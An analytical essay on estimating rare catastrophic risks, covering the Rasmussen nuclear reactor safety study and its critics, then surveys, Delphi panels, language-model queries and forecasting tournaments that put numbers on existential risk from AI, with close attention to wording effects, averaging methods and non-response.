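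A fault tree traces a failure back to its causes. For example, safety equipment needs alternating current for its machinery and direct current for its controls, and losing either disables it. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the chance of losing at least one is very nearly the sum, 2 in 1,000. Alternating current can come from either the grid or the plant's diesel generators and is lost only if both fail, so the analyst multiplies their chances of failing. The team extended each tree until it reached failures for which there were records.

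They then combined their estimates for the plant in Virginia, one of their two model plants. They expected the grid supply there to fail about 0.2 times a year. The backup system that carries off heat would then fail 1.5 times in 10,000, and in a fifth of cases nobody would restore grid power within about an hour. Multiplying these numbers gives 0.2 × 0.00015 × 0.2 = 0.000006, or six core melts in a million reactor-years from this sequence.

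The figure of 1.5 in 10,000 already includes a connection between the failures, because some of the backup system's pumps run on electricity and the system is therefore less reliable in a power cut. With grid power available, it would fail only 4 times in 100,000. An analyst who used that figure would have underestimated the probability of this accident almost fourfold.

Connections like this are the weak point of the method. Suppose a plant has two pumps, either of which can cool the core, and each fails 1 time in 100. If their failures are independent, both fail together 1 time in 10,000. But if a tenth of each pump's failures have a cause that disables both, such as a mechanic setting both wrongly, that shared cause alone disables both pumps 0.1 × 0.01 of the time, or 1 time in 1,000. Coincidental double failures add less than 1 in 10,000, so the total chance of losing both pumps is about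 eleven times the figure for independent failures. A third pump would cut the independent figure to 1 in a million, but it would barely help if the same mechanic set that one wrongly too.

Engineers call this common-cause failure (Rasmussen's team wrote "common mode"). The team described it as the most uncertain area of their study and searched for shared causes at every stage. They reported that it usually made less difference than they had expected, because a single failed system or human error was often enough to complete an accident sequence.

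Sometimes they had no data on shared causes of failure and had to choose a number. In one case, two safety systems each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in an earthquake. They reasoned that the probability of both failing lay between one in a million, if the failures were independent, and 1 in 1,000, if one always accompanied the other. They took the midpoint on a logarithmic scale, about 3 in 100,000, with a possible error of a factor of 30 in either direction. The choice hardly affected the total, because earthquakes contributed so little to it, but they had not based the midpoint on any observation of systems failing together.

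The team had judged, without calculating the risk, that fires were unlikely to matter much. Shortly before they finished, burning cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama disabled many of its backup systems. The team then estimated that fires like this one could cause a core melt about once in 100,000 reactor-years, 20% of the figure for all other causes. They decided that their original judgement still held, because the addition fell within the uncertainty they had already stated. This was rather lenient, since they had estimated the risk of fire only after one happened to break out, and they could not do the same for accidents that had not happened yet.

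### One in 20,000

The team estimated 6 core melts in 100,000 reactor-years for the Virginia plant and 3 in 100,000 for their other model, a Pennsylvania plant with a different type of reactor. They gave the average as 5 in 100,000, or 1 in 20,000, with an upper bound of 30 in 100,000. They expected the United States to have 100 reactors by about 1980, which made the chance of a core melt somewhere in the country 1 in 200 each year. If that rate continued for thirty years, the chance of at least one core melt would be about 14%.

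This disappointed the AEC, whose general manager had wanted the new report to "bury" WASH-740. James Ramey, its most influential commissioner, resisted any estimate of deaths until May 1973, when Rasmussen presented a rough figure of one in a million for a core melt with serious health consequences. Rasmussen had done little fault-tree work by then, and Wellock describes the figure as "more judgment than method". That September, Rasmussen told Congress he expected the report to be fairly favourable to nuclear power.

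The draft of August 1974 put the probability of a core melt at 1 in 17,000. The team thought most core melts would do little harm outside the plant, so an accident that seriously harmed the public was less likely than that. Wellock credits the draft with ending the belief among regulators that a meltdown was a one-in-a-million event. The causes were also a surprise. Regulators had designed their rules around the rupture of a large pipe, but the team found that at the Virginia plant a core melt was about seven times as likely to start with the smallest class of leak, mainly because small leaks happen more often. Human error was another large contributor.

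Rasmussen would probably not have reached this result if he had simply been giving his sponsors the answer they wanted. The executive summary is more open to that suspicion. According to Wellock, it grew out of a section that Ramey had added to compare nuclear power with everyday dangers, partly for public relations. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's summary included the following comparisons.

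| Event in the United States | 100 or more deaths | 1,000 or more deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Aeroplane crash | 1 in 2 years | 1 in 2,000 years |
| Fire | 1 in 7 years | 1 in 200 years |
| Earthquake | 1 in 20 years | 1 in 50 years |
| Meteorite impact | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |
| Accident at one of 100 reactors | 1 in 100,000 years | 1 in 1,000,000 years |

The summary also put a person's yearly chance of dying in a reactor accident at one in 5 billion, compared with one in 4,000 for motor vehicles.

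The table's figure for aeroplane crashes that killed 100 passengers came from counting past crashes, but the bottom row, for reactor accidents that killed 100 people, came entirely from the model because no such accident had happened. The table presents both kinds of number in the same form. The study gives its uncertainty in small notes under the graphs, as a factor of 5 either way on the reactor probabilities and a factor of 4 on the numbers of deaths. Its answer to the question "How likely is a core melt accident?" is 1 in 20,000, with no range.

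The comparison also covered only deaths soon after the accident. In a footnote, the authors explained that they had no figures for the long-term effects of other kinds of accident. By the summary's estimates, an accident with a probability of one in a million per reactor-year would cause fewer than ten early deaths, but also up to 170 fatal cancers a year, mostly over a few decades. If that rate lasted for thirty years, the cancers would kill about 5,000 people, none of whom appear in the table.

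Many of the failure rates for individual parts were uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100. A computer drew values at random from these ranges to calculate the total risk from thousands of combinations of failures, and the spread in the results gave the stated range. The total can be more certain than the individual rates because errors in unrelated parts tend to cancel. More fundamentally, the method can't allow for an accident sequence that nobody thought of. The authors acknowledged that they couldn't prove their list complete, but thought it unlikely that they had missed anything that would change the overall risk significantly.

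### The Lewis review and the withdrawal

When the study came out, the new regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), issued a press release that called the results an "objective and meaningful estimate" of the risk and repeated the claim that nuclear plants were about 10,000 times less likely than other human activities to cause fatal accidents. Supporters of nuclear power also used the study in Congress to argue for the Price-Anderson Act. This troubled Representative Morris Udall, who chaired the House committee that oversaw the NRC, and he asked for a review. In July 1977 the NRC set up a group of outside experts under Harold Lewis, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara. The group reported in September 1978.

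Hendrie (1979), the NRC's chairman, sent Congress a policy statement setting out the findings of Lewis and his colleagues. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities in Rasmussen's report were too high or too low, but they believed the error bounds were "greatly understated" because the data were often inadequate, nobody could quantify common-cause failures, and some of the statistics were questionable. They also found that the executive summary described the report poorly. They added that Rasmussen's staff had evaded or ignored some valid criticism of the draft, and had written so unclearly that outside experts struggled to follow the reasoning.

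Even when the best estimate stays the same, the range around it determines what the estimate can be used for. With a factor of 5 either way, 1 in 20,000 could be anything from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 4,000. If the proper factor were 30, the factor Rasmussen's team had used for two systems in an earthquake, the upper end would be about 1 in 670 reactor-years. A country with 100 reactors could then expect a core melt about every seven years, a risk that nobody could honestly rank alongside meteorites.

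The review group also praised the study as a substantial advance on earlier attempts and the most complete picture of reactor accidents then available. The group considered event trees and fault trees the best tool for estimating the probabilities when there was adequate data.

On 18 January 1979 the NRC accepted these findings. The commissioners withdrew any endorsement of the executive summary and stated that they did not regard the study's estimate of the overall risk as reliable, but they supported wider use of the method. Staff could use it to compare accident sequences or alternative designs. They were not to estimate the absolute probability of a system failure unless they had adequate data, and they were not to make the study's probabilities the main basis for any regulatory decision. The Lewis review was to be sent out with every copy of the summary.

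Five days later, on The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Nuclear Reactors*, four people who had read the review drew different conclusions from it. Lewis thought it meant only that "we're not as clear" about how safe nuclear power was, not that it was less safe than people had believed. Henry Kendall, an MIT physicist who had helped found the Union of Concerned Scientists, thought the review had demolished the industry's claim of proven safety. He said that nobody could rule out that reactors were "genuinely unsafe", though this might not be true. John Taylor, who ran the reactor business at Westinghouse, denied that the NRC had withdrawn its endorsement, and pointed to twenty years without a death from a nuclear accident at a power plant. Udall said that reactors might be safer or less safe than the study had claimed.

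Udall had the strongest argument, because a finding that the uncertainty is larger than stated doesn't support either side. Kendall came close to treating it as evidence of danger, and Taylor relied on a clean record that was much too short to establish odds like 1 in 20,000. Udall also thought that Rasmussen had been trying to "quantify things that aren't quantifiable", but Kendall said that engineers might be able to do it one day with more operating experience.

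Kendall also said that the AEC had badly needed a report declaring reactors safe, "and that's what they got". He was careful not to accuse Rasmussen of dishonesty, and suggested that results sometimes come out the way people want without anyone intending it. This explanation fits the summary much better than the core-melt figure, which was higher than the AEC had expected.

### Three Mile Island

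On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and cooling water escaped. The operators misread what was happening and cut back the emergency cooling, and part of the core melted. No one died in the accident itself.

The Three Mile Island accident gave mixed results as a test of Rasmussen's study. It was caused by a small leak made worse by human error, a kind of sequence that Rasmussen's team had found more important than a large broken pipe. They had also predicted that the most likely core melt would cause less than one death outside the plant, and the accident was consistent with that.

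The accident fitted the study's probability less well. The study counted about 200 reactor-years of commercial operation by 1975, and as the number of plants grew from about 50 to 72, the total reached roughly 400 by the time of the accident. At 1 in 20,000 per reactor-year, the chance of any core melt in that time was only about 2%. At the team's upper bound it was about 11%, and at 1 in 1,000 it was about 33%. Anyone who had considered 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 20,000 equally plausible before the accident should therefore have favoured the higher rate by about 17 to 1 afterwards. That is fairly strong evidence from a single accident, although an unlikely event can still happen early. It also supports the Lewis group's complaint, because a wider range would have given more weight to rates at which such an early accident was unsurprising.

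In *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), Wellock writes that the accident "destroyed a reactor, but it saved a report". The January statement had discouraged NRC staff from using risk assessment, and one official recalled its "chilling effect". The commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment. By 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for reviewing licences, writing requirements, assessing new designs and deciding what to inspect. Wellock is the NRC's historian and tells this as a story of vindication, but the basic sequence of events isn't in dispute.

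One accident could renew interest in the method without restoring confidence in the summary because the method was also useful for finding a plant's weak points. At the Virginia plant, two valves kept high-pressure reactor water out of a low-pressure pipe leading outside the containment. Operators had no way to notice if one valve had failed, so it could stay broken until the second one failed too. Rasmussen's team estimated that this accident would happen about 4 times in a million reactor-years and found that it dominated the risk of a large release at the plant. They calculated that testing each valve monthly would make it about 20 times less likely.

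That advice would be sound even if the 4 in a million were wrong by a factor of ten, because an engineer needs to know only that the valves are a serious weakness and that a cheap test would help. The meteorite comparison would fail with an error of that size, because it depends on two absolute numbers matching. The Three Mile Island accident confirmed that analysts could use the trees to find weaknesses. It didn't show that the overall total was right, and if anything it suggested that the total was too low. Wellock thinks it also helped that analysts no longer had to prove reactors were the safest of all technologies and could concentrate on making them safer.

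### The record since 1979

Decades of further operation have not settled whether 1 in 20,000 was right. The United States has had around 100 power reactors running for most of the time since the accident, bringing its total to about 5,000 reactor-years. Three Mile Island is still the only core melt at an American plant of the type that Rasmussen studied. That is a rate of about 1 in 5,000 per reactor-year, which is four times his team's estimate and just inside their upper bound.

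However, one event isn't enough to estimate a rate precisely. With one core melt in 5,000 reactor-years, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 in 200,000 to 1 in 900 per reactor-year. Rasmussen's estimate lies within it, but so do rates ten times lower and higher.

The plants have also changed. Rasmussen's team warned against applying their estimate to more than 100 reactors or for more than about five years, because they expected later plants to be safer. Regulators and operators made changes to equipment and training in response to Three Mile Island, and used risk assessment to choose some of them. A low rate of accidents since then could mean that the original estimate was too high, or that people acted on the weaknesses found in the study.

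The worldwide record is larger, but the meltdown rate it gives depends on whether one counts melted cores or accidents. Power reactors of all types have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years. In that time five cores have melted, one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima in 2011, or about 1 per 4,000 reactor-years. Counting accidents gives three, or about 1 per 7,000, because a single earthquake and tsunami cut the power to all three Fukushima reactors. Rasmussen's team had considered earthquakes and tidal waves and found them unlikely to affect the overall risk, given the safety rules for designing American plants.

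## Surveys that ask AI researchers for a percentage

Rasmussen's team could start from the failure rates of pumps and valves. AI researchers have no similar records for the steps that might lead to a catastrophe, so the most often quoted figures come from polls of experts, the method the AEC used for reactor accidents in 1957.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, runs the best-known of these polls. Katja Grace has led all four rounds, in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, a defence of the survey's methods, she writes that people have often assumed that nobody who works on AI worries about it ending humanity. If that were true, the public would have strong reason to feel reassured, and asking many researchers is a way to find out.

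### The 2023 survey

The 2023 round is the main source of the claim that AI researchers put the risk of extinction at 5%. Grace, Stewart and colleagues tried to contact everyone who had published in 2022 at five major AI conferences or in one leading journal (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). They had 18,459 working email addresses, offered $50 for completing the survey and received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%.

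Almost every respondent got two questions about extreme harm. For the first, they had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" (machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers) will exist at some point, and then divide 100% among possible long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The second, at the end of the survey, was one of three more direct questions, chosen at random for each person.

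| What respondents put a probability on | Answers | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Extremely bad" outcomes, assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 9.0% | 5% |
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |

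Each of these questions covers severe disempowerment as well as extinction. Severe disempowerment could leave billions of people alive but with no say over their future. Grace included it because she wanted to cover anything that would effectively be the end of humanity. She concedes that literal extinction may account for only a small part of the probability respondents gave. A median of 5% therefore doesn't mean the typical researcher sees a 5% chance of everyone dying.

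### What the wording changes

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. Yet the mean answer to the question about control was 3.2 percentage points higher than the mean for the general question. Each person saw only one version, so no individual contradicted themselves. But Grace and her colleagues had assigned the versions at random, and if the wording made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large less than one time in a hundred. Naming a way for the disaster to happen seems to have made it sound more likely.

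Adding a deadline of 100 years lowered the mean by only 1.8 percentage points. Most respondents may expect any disaster to come within a century, or they may have reacted to the word "extinction" and paid little attention to the date.

The mean answer to the first question in the table was 9.0%, little more than half the mean for the general question, which makes it harder to reconcile with the others. The first question covers a wider range of bad outcomes than the general one and assumes that very advanced AI arrives. Both differences should push the answers up, unless respondents see much of the danger in weaker AI. Having to divide 100% among several outcomes may have made people think harder about the good and middling ones.

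The trend also depends on the question. Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability of "extremely bad" outcomes fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean answer to the general question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%. A journalist could have used these results to report either that researchers were becoming less worried or that their views had barely changed.

Researchers' forecasts can differ by decades depending on how the question is asked. When Grace and colleagues asked when machines would outperform people at every task, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. When they asked about every occupation, the date was 2116. The two events are almost the same, and the survey's designers don't know why the forecasts are about 70 years apart.

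In one experiment, college graduates gave estimates of existential risk from AI that differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. Estimates were far lower in the group that first saw examples of unlikely events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and had to answer in the form "1 in X". Grace doubts that AI researchers would react as strongly, because those who had thought more about the subject, and so had probably met other examples of rare events, gave similar or somewhat higher figures. Her argument is reasonable, but nobody has tested her respondents with the same examples and answer format.

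### A median that doubled

AI Impacts ran the next round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on a Hungarian financial news site, 2,052 of the 19,874 people invited responded, or 10%. After the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake, 1,580 respondents were left. The median answer to the general question had risen from 5% to 10%.

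The median doubled in about a year, but the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The median moved so far because respondents favour round numbers. If few people choose 6%, 7% or 8%, the median jumps from 5% to 10% as soon as half the respondents say 10% or more. In 2023, 51.4% did so on the question about losing control, which had a median of 10%, while fewer than half did so on the general question. In December 2024, the share was 51% for all three versions combined. It can be enough for a few people in every hundred to switch from 5% to 10% for the median to double.

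Portfolio also reports that 26% of respondents gave at least a 25% chance. This spread matters more than whether the median answer was 5% or 10%. The answers were about 21 months old when they were published. The organisers think they probably reached too few people at the leading AI companies, whose researchers now publish less at the conferences the survey draws its names from.

### One set of answers, three averages

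The choice of average can change the result even more than the wording of the question. Suppose five experts answer 0.01%, 0.1%, 1%, 10% and 50%. The median, or middle answer, is 1%. The mean is 12.2%, mostly because one expert answered 50%.

Forecasting researchers often use a third method, the geometric mean of odds. They convert each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), so 50% becomes 1 and 10% becomes about 0.11. They then multiply the five odds and take the fifth root, which gives about 0.0102. Converting that back to a probability gives 1.0%.

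Changing one answer shows how each method treats extreme opinions.

| Answers | Median | Mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The original five | 1% | 12.2% | 1.0% |
| The 50% becomes 90% | 1% | 20.2% | 1.6% |
| The 0.01% becomes 0.000001% | 1% | 12.2% | 0.16% |

The mean depends heavily on the most worried expert and hardly at all on how unworried the others are. With pooled odds, one expert who is extremely confident of safety can greatly lower the result. The median doesn't depend on how extreme either expert's answer is.

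The best method depends on why the experts disagree. If exactly one of the five is right and each is equally likely to be, the mean is the correct probability. If all five are making rough estimates from the same evidence and each is off by some factor, pooling the odds makes more sense, because errors in opposite directions tend to cancel. The median is the middle expert's estimate, which is useful for reporting opinion, but being in the middle isn't in itself a reason to believe an estimate.

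Pooling odds in the AI Impacts survey has another problem, which is that a single answer of 0% makes the product zero, whatever the other answers are. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that the middle 90% of the 1,321 answers to the general question in 2023 ran from 0% to 70%. An analyst would have to replace each zero with some small number, and choosing one in a million instead of one in a thousand would lower the result.

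Forecasts of dates involve similar choices. Respondents gave a few dates with probabilities attached, and Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, explains that an analyst must use judgement to fit a curve to each person's answers and then combine the curves. For the extinction questions, the simplest remedy is to print the median, the mean and the spread together. In 2023 the mean was more than three times the median, so either figure alone would have given a poor idea of what researchers think.

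### Round numbers and missing replies

People tend to answer in whole numbers, so someone who thinks the chance of disaster is tiny may still write 1%. Grace wouldn't be surprised if many of the answers of 0% and 1% stood for tiny fractions of a percent. She notes that this hardly affects the usual averages. If a quarter of respondents wrote 1% but meant one in a million, correcting their answers would lower the mean by only a quarter of a percentage point and leave a median of 5% unchanged, but it would cut the pooled odds to a tenth of their previous value.

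Grace thinks people who answer 5% don't mean a minuscule probability, because someone with a one-in-a-million hunch would more naturally round it to 0% or 1%. She also points to the many answers above 10%, which can't all be misplaced attempts at a very small number. Her argument about the size of the answers is persuasive, but the answers are still coarse. A person who writes 5% may have no reason to prefer it to 3% or 8%, so a reader who treats the difference between 5% and 10% as a measurement is assuming too much precision.

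The missing replies are a bigger concern, since 85% of the people contacted in 2023 didn't take part. If their answers to the general question had averaged 5%, the mean for everyone contacted would have been about 6.7%, compared with 16.2% among those who replied. There is no evidence that the people who didn't reply were that much less worried, but the replies alone can't rule it out.

Grace gives several arguments against a large bias. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so most people didn't know they would face questions about extinction. Of those who answered any questions, 95% reached the end, so few people left in protest when the subject came up. Some of the bias she could measure would make the figures too low, because people who had been undergraduates in Asia were less likely than others to respond, but gave a higher median risk when they did.

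Her best evidence comes from respondents who had given "little" or "very little" thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Fear of AI is unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, yet their median was also 5%. Only 10.3% of all respondents said they were particularly interested in the subject. Both findings make it hard to believe that a small group of alarmed researchers produced the headline figure.

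The same evidence makes the answers less convincing as expert judgements. The survey's example of "very little" thought was "I can't remember thinking about this", and people who chose it still gave a percentage. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), which studied a different group, reports that many AI experts are highly skilled in machine learning but have had limited exposure to the main ideas of AI safety. Knowing how to train a model is only part of what someone would need to know to estimate the risk of extinction.

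Answers can be much higher in a more self-selected audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) put nearly the same question to people attending a Harvard talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Soares co-wrote the book and gave the talk. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the median rose from the 40–60% range to the 60–80% range. The starting median was about ten times that of the AI researchers. The question told people to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded, which probably raised their answers, but most of the audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject.

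### A catastrophe of a different size

Researchers can also let a small group of experts learn from one another instead of polling thousands of people separately. In the Delphi method, experts answer anonymously, read the other members' ratings and reasons, and then revise their own. This is meant to remove disagreements that come from misunderstanding the question while keeping the real ones.

Saeri, Graham and colleagues ran three such rounds with 272 experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The panel considered 24 kinds of AI risk, from discrimination to weapons, and divided its probability for each among five levels of harm. It gave 18 of the 24 at least a 10% chance of reaching the top level, "catastrophic", by late 2030. The highest figure was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or designing weapons.

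These probabilities assume business as usual, in which governments and organisations continue their existing practices but add no further measures against AI risks. When the experts assumed pragmatic precautions, only five risks stayed above 10%, although all 24 stayed above 5%.

A harm counted as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible damage on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democracy worldwide. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and a financial loss could meet the definition without killing anyone. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005. The risks that stayed above 10% even with precautions included inequality and unemployment, which could plausibly cost that much without coming close to ending humanity.

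Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these problems. They warn that experts may have focused on whichever harm was easiest to quantify, and that the thresholds may not be equivalent, since a permanent dictatorship might belong with 100 million deaths instead of one million. They describe the 10% line as a reference level for comparing the risks, and say that a small change in the definitions could move a risk across it. Their 95% confidence interval for the top figure, 16.9% to 26.4%, applies to the panel's average belief, and the true risk could lie well outside it.

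Press coverage left out much of this. *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*, an article on the Australian technology site IDM, did give the definition near the top. But it then said that many frameworks for governing risk treat a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years as "intolerable" and would normally require action. This makes the 10% line look like a safety limit that AI has exceeded, although the researchers chose it only for comparison.

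*Will AI End Humanity?*, from the Indian broadcaster NDTV, reduced the 24 separate results to a single "10 per cent chance" of catastrophic harm. This figure appeared shortly after an estimate by the Nobel laureate and AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton that there was a 10% chance AI could kill everyone. NDTV included the thresholds for deaths and losses, but the matching percentages made two very different events look alike.

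The single figure also understates what the panel believed. The chance of at least one catastrophe can't be lower than the chance of the most likely one, which the panel put at 21.5%. Eighteen independent risks of 10% each would give a total of 1 − 0.9^18, or about 85%, but this method would exaggerate the total here because the risks overlap. For example, an AI system that helped someone make a biological weapon could count under two of them. The panel's separate answers don't determine how far above 21.5% the total lies.

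### Experts who would rather not say

In November 2026 the newspaper *Svenska Dagbladet* asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts about the risk that advanced AI would cause "the downfall of humanity" before 2050. It defined downfall as extinction or a comparable permanent and serious loss of human control over the future, so the question was close to the AI Impacts one but had a nearer deadline. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof*, a summary on a Swedish news service, reports that the highest answers came from three mathematics professors at Chalmers University of Technology, who put the risk at 60–80%. Others considered the risk low and the evidence for a catastrophe very weak. A third group said far too little is known to make an estimate.

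Fifty people chosen by a newspaper can't represent a profession, and three colleagues at one university may well have influenced one another. The survey is more useful for its third group, who think no estimate is possible, because an average can't include their opinion. If ten people say 5% and ten say that no estimate is possible, the average is still 5%, but it leaves out half the panel.

The AI Impacts surveys give respondents little room to express that opinion. When Grace and colleagues cleaned the data, they removed answers that weren't numbers unless the meaning was clear. On average, 96% of the people who saw an ordinary question answered it. This high rate is good protection against bias from people dropping out, but it also shows how readily researchers will produce a figure when asked for one, though not how many of them thought they had grounds for it. Grace calls the forecasts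 rough guesses and says that people should often respond to them with more careful study instead of acting on the exact numbers.

Researchers can also say what they want done without giving a probability. In the 2023 survey, 35% said that slower AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, and 38% said faster. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported on a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems. The two surveys asked different questions, so they don't establish how far opinion has shifted. But the second result is easier to interpret than a median of 5%, which one person might consider an emergency and another an acceptable risk given the benefits.

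### Asking the language models

Also in November 2026, Kauk put the general AI Impacts question, word for word, to 241 language models from 33 developers. He asked each model five times at every level of reasoning it offered. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the human respondents' 0% to 70%. In 88% of the answers, the models chose loss of control over AI as the most likely cause.

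The models' agreement is less remarkable than it would be among independent experts, because developers train them on much of the same text, including the published surveys and years of argument about them. Treating the models as 241 separate opinions would give their mean a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points, half that of the human survey, but it would count the same sources many times.

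Kauk thinks the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements, and several of his results support this. About 18% of the models' explanations referred to surveys, experts or forecasters. Longer reasoning hardly changed the estimates, although it raised the upper end of the models' ranges. The 10% median from the December 2024 survey can't be the source of all the models' answers, because half the models came out before 5 March 2026, six months before AI Impacts published that median. But one of the 2023 questions already had a median of 10%, and such a round number appears often in other writing about AI risk.

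More expensive models, which are usually more capable, gave higher estimates, which doesn't fit a simple echo so well. The typical figure rose from 7.0% for models costing $0.03 per million tokens (the pieces of text that a model processes) to 13.2% for those costing $16. Kauk suggests that capable models' estimates might reflect some information about their own abilities, but says that his data don't show this. Larger models may instead have retained more of what worried researchers have written, or their developers may have trained them to answer differently.

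Kauk suggests testing whether the stated risk tracks the models' measured capabilities, and whether it stays the same when developers leave published estimates out of the training data. Until someone runs such tests, the 10% is good evidence of how language models answer the question but very weak evidence about the risk itself. Kauk warns that the models' answers may suggest a consensus that doesn't exist among humans. Someone who gets about 10% from three chatbots could easily mistake the repetition for confirmation.

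## Forecasting tournaments and expert panels on AI risk

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute had experts and superforecasters debate threats to humanity for four months, and rewarded them for accurate forecasts and persuasive reasons. By contrast, the 2023 AI Impacts survey offered $50 to everyone who completed it, regardless of how much thought they gave their percentages.

One of the institute's researchers, the psychologist Philip Tetlock, had long studied why expert predictions are hard to check. The economist Tim Harford wrote in a 2026 newspaper column that Tetlock's solution was to tie each forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. This method can't work for extinction, but Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, still wanted a set of reference figures. He told an interviewer that without such figures, people in a policy debate struggle to discuss where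 they disagree.

### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. It had 169 participants, about half of them superforecasters and half experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers. (Published accounts disagree about which group had 89 members and which had 80.)

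The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then debated them in teams of only superforecasters or only experts. The organisers then mixed the two groups, and finally had each team read another team's arguments. Participants could revise their forecasts throughout.

A Brier score can be calculated only once the outcome is known, and a question about 2100 would take 78 years to resolve, which is too long to reward participants. For the long-range questions, the organisers therefore also asked participants to predict the other forecasters' answers and scored them on how close they came, a method forecasting researchers call reciprocal scoring. The idea is that if the others are skilled and trying to be right, their median answer will probably be near the truth, so the best way to predict it is to work out the truth as carefully as possible.

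Scoring participants on how well they predict other forecasters' answers gives those with unusual opinions a reason to set their own views aside. A participant who believes the risk is 20% but expects superforecasters to say 0.4% scores best by predicting 0.4%. Her own 20% is a separate answer, and this method can't test its accuracy. If all the forecasters expect one another to say 1%, they can all get a perfect score by saying 1%, even if the evidence supports 30%.

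People who are good at predicting other forecasters' answers, which reciprocal scoring measures, also tend to do well on short-range questions, although it is unclear whether this holds over decades. In the tournament, the participants with the best reciprocal scores gave the lowest probabilities of AI disaster, and the most worried participants overestimated how worried everyone else was. This is some evidence for the low figures. But people often assume that others think roughly as they do, which gives an advantage in reciprocal scoring to anyone whose opinion is close to the median, whether or not that opinion is right.

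### Superforecasters and experts

The tournament defined a catastrophe as more than 10% of people dying within five years, and extinction as the world's population falling below 5,000. The median forecasts for 2100 were as follows.

| Event caused by AI by 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Death of more than 10% of people within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

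The experts' figures are about six times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and eight times for extinction. Dividing each group's extinction figure by its catastrophe figure shows roughly how likely the group thinks a catastrophe would be to kill nearly everyone. The results are similar, at 18% for the superforecasters and 25% for the experts, so most of their disagreement was about whether AI would cause a catastrophe at all.

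The superforecasters also disagreed among themselves. Their median for extinction by AI before the end of 2030 was 0.0001%, or one in a million. At the first stage, one had said 21.9% and at least one zero. In a group of 80 to 90 people, the 21.9% forecast alone would raise the mean to about 0.25%, over 2,000 times the median.

Other skilled forecasters have been much more worried. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) mentions nine "expert forecasters" who in 2023 gave a 30.5% chance of AI killing most of humanity by 2200. The article contrasts this with the tournament's 2.1% and 0.38%, which it attributes to superforecasters and "other experts". Both figures were the superforecasters' medians, and the article omits the AI experts' much higher medians. The philosopher Carissa Véliz, whose book the article quotes, thinks the superforecasters are probably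 closer to the truth, but takes the wide range of predictions as a sign that "we are clueless".

Superforecasters considered AI risk important despite giving it a low probability. Both they and the experts made AI a priority for additional money, even though the superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe on the same scale by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for AI.

The organisers had hoped that people with an incentive to persuade each other would move closer to agreement. After months of debate, millions of words and thousands of forecasts, the two groups were still far apart on AI. Some of the debate was poor. One participant later wrote that only about a third of his group took part, and another saw forecasts that gave an event a higher probability of happening by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. Others thought the best discussions came in the later stages. The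 lack of agreement could mean that argument doesn't change people's minds about AI, or that many participants didn't argue very hard.

### Eight weeks between two camps

The Forecasting Research Institute tested the second explanation in April and May 2023 with a much smaller group. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how people who disagreed about AI worked together to find out why. There were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two domain experts. The 11 concerned participants were all domain experts, whom the organisers found through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through others in the effective altruism movement. Because the organisers picked people for their opposing views, the two groups' forecasts don't represent superforecasters or experts in general.

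Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so laziness and misunderstanding are poor explanations for what followed.

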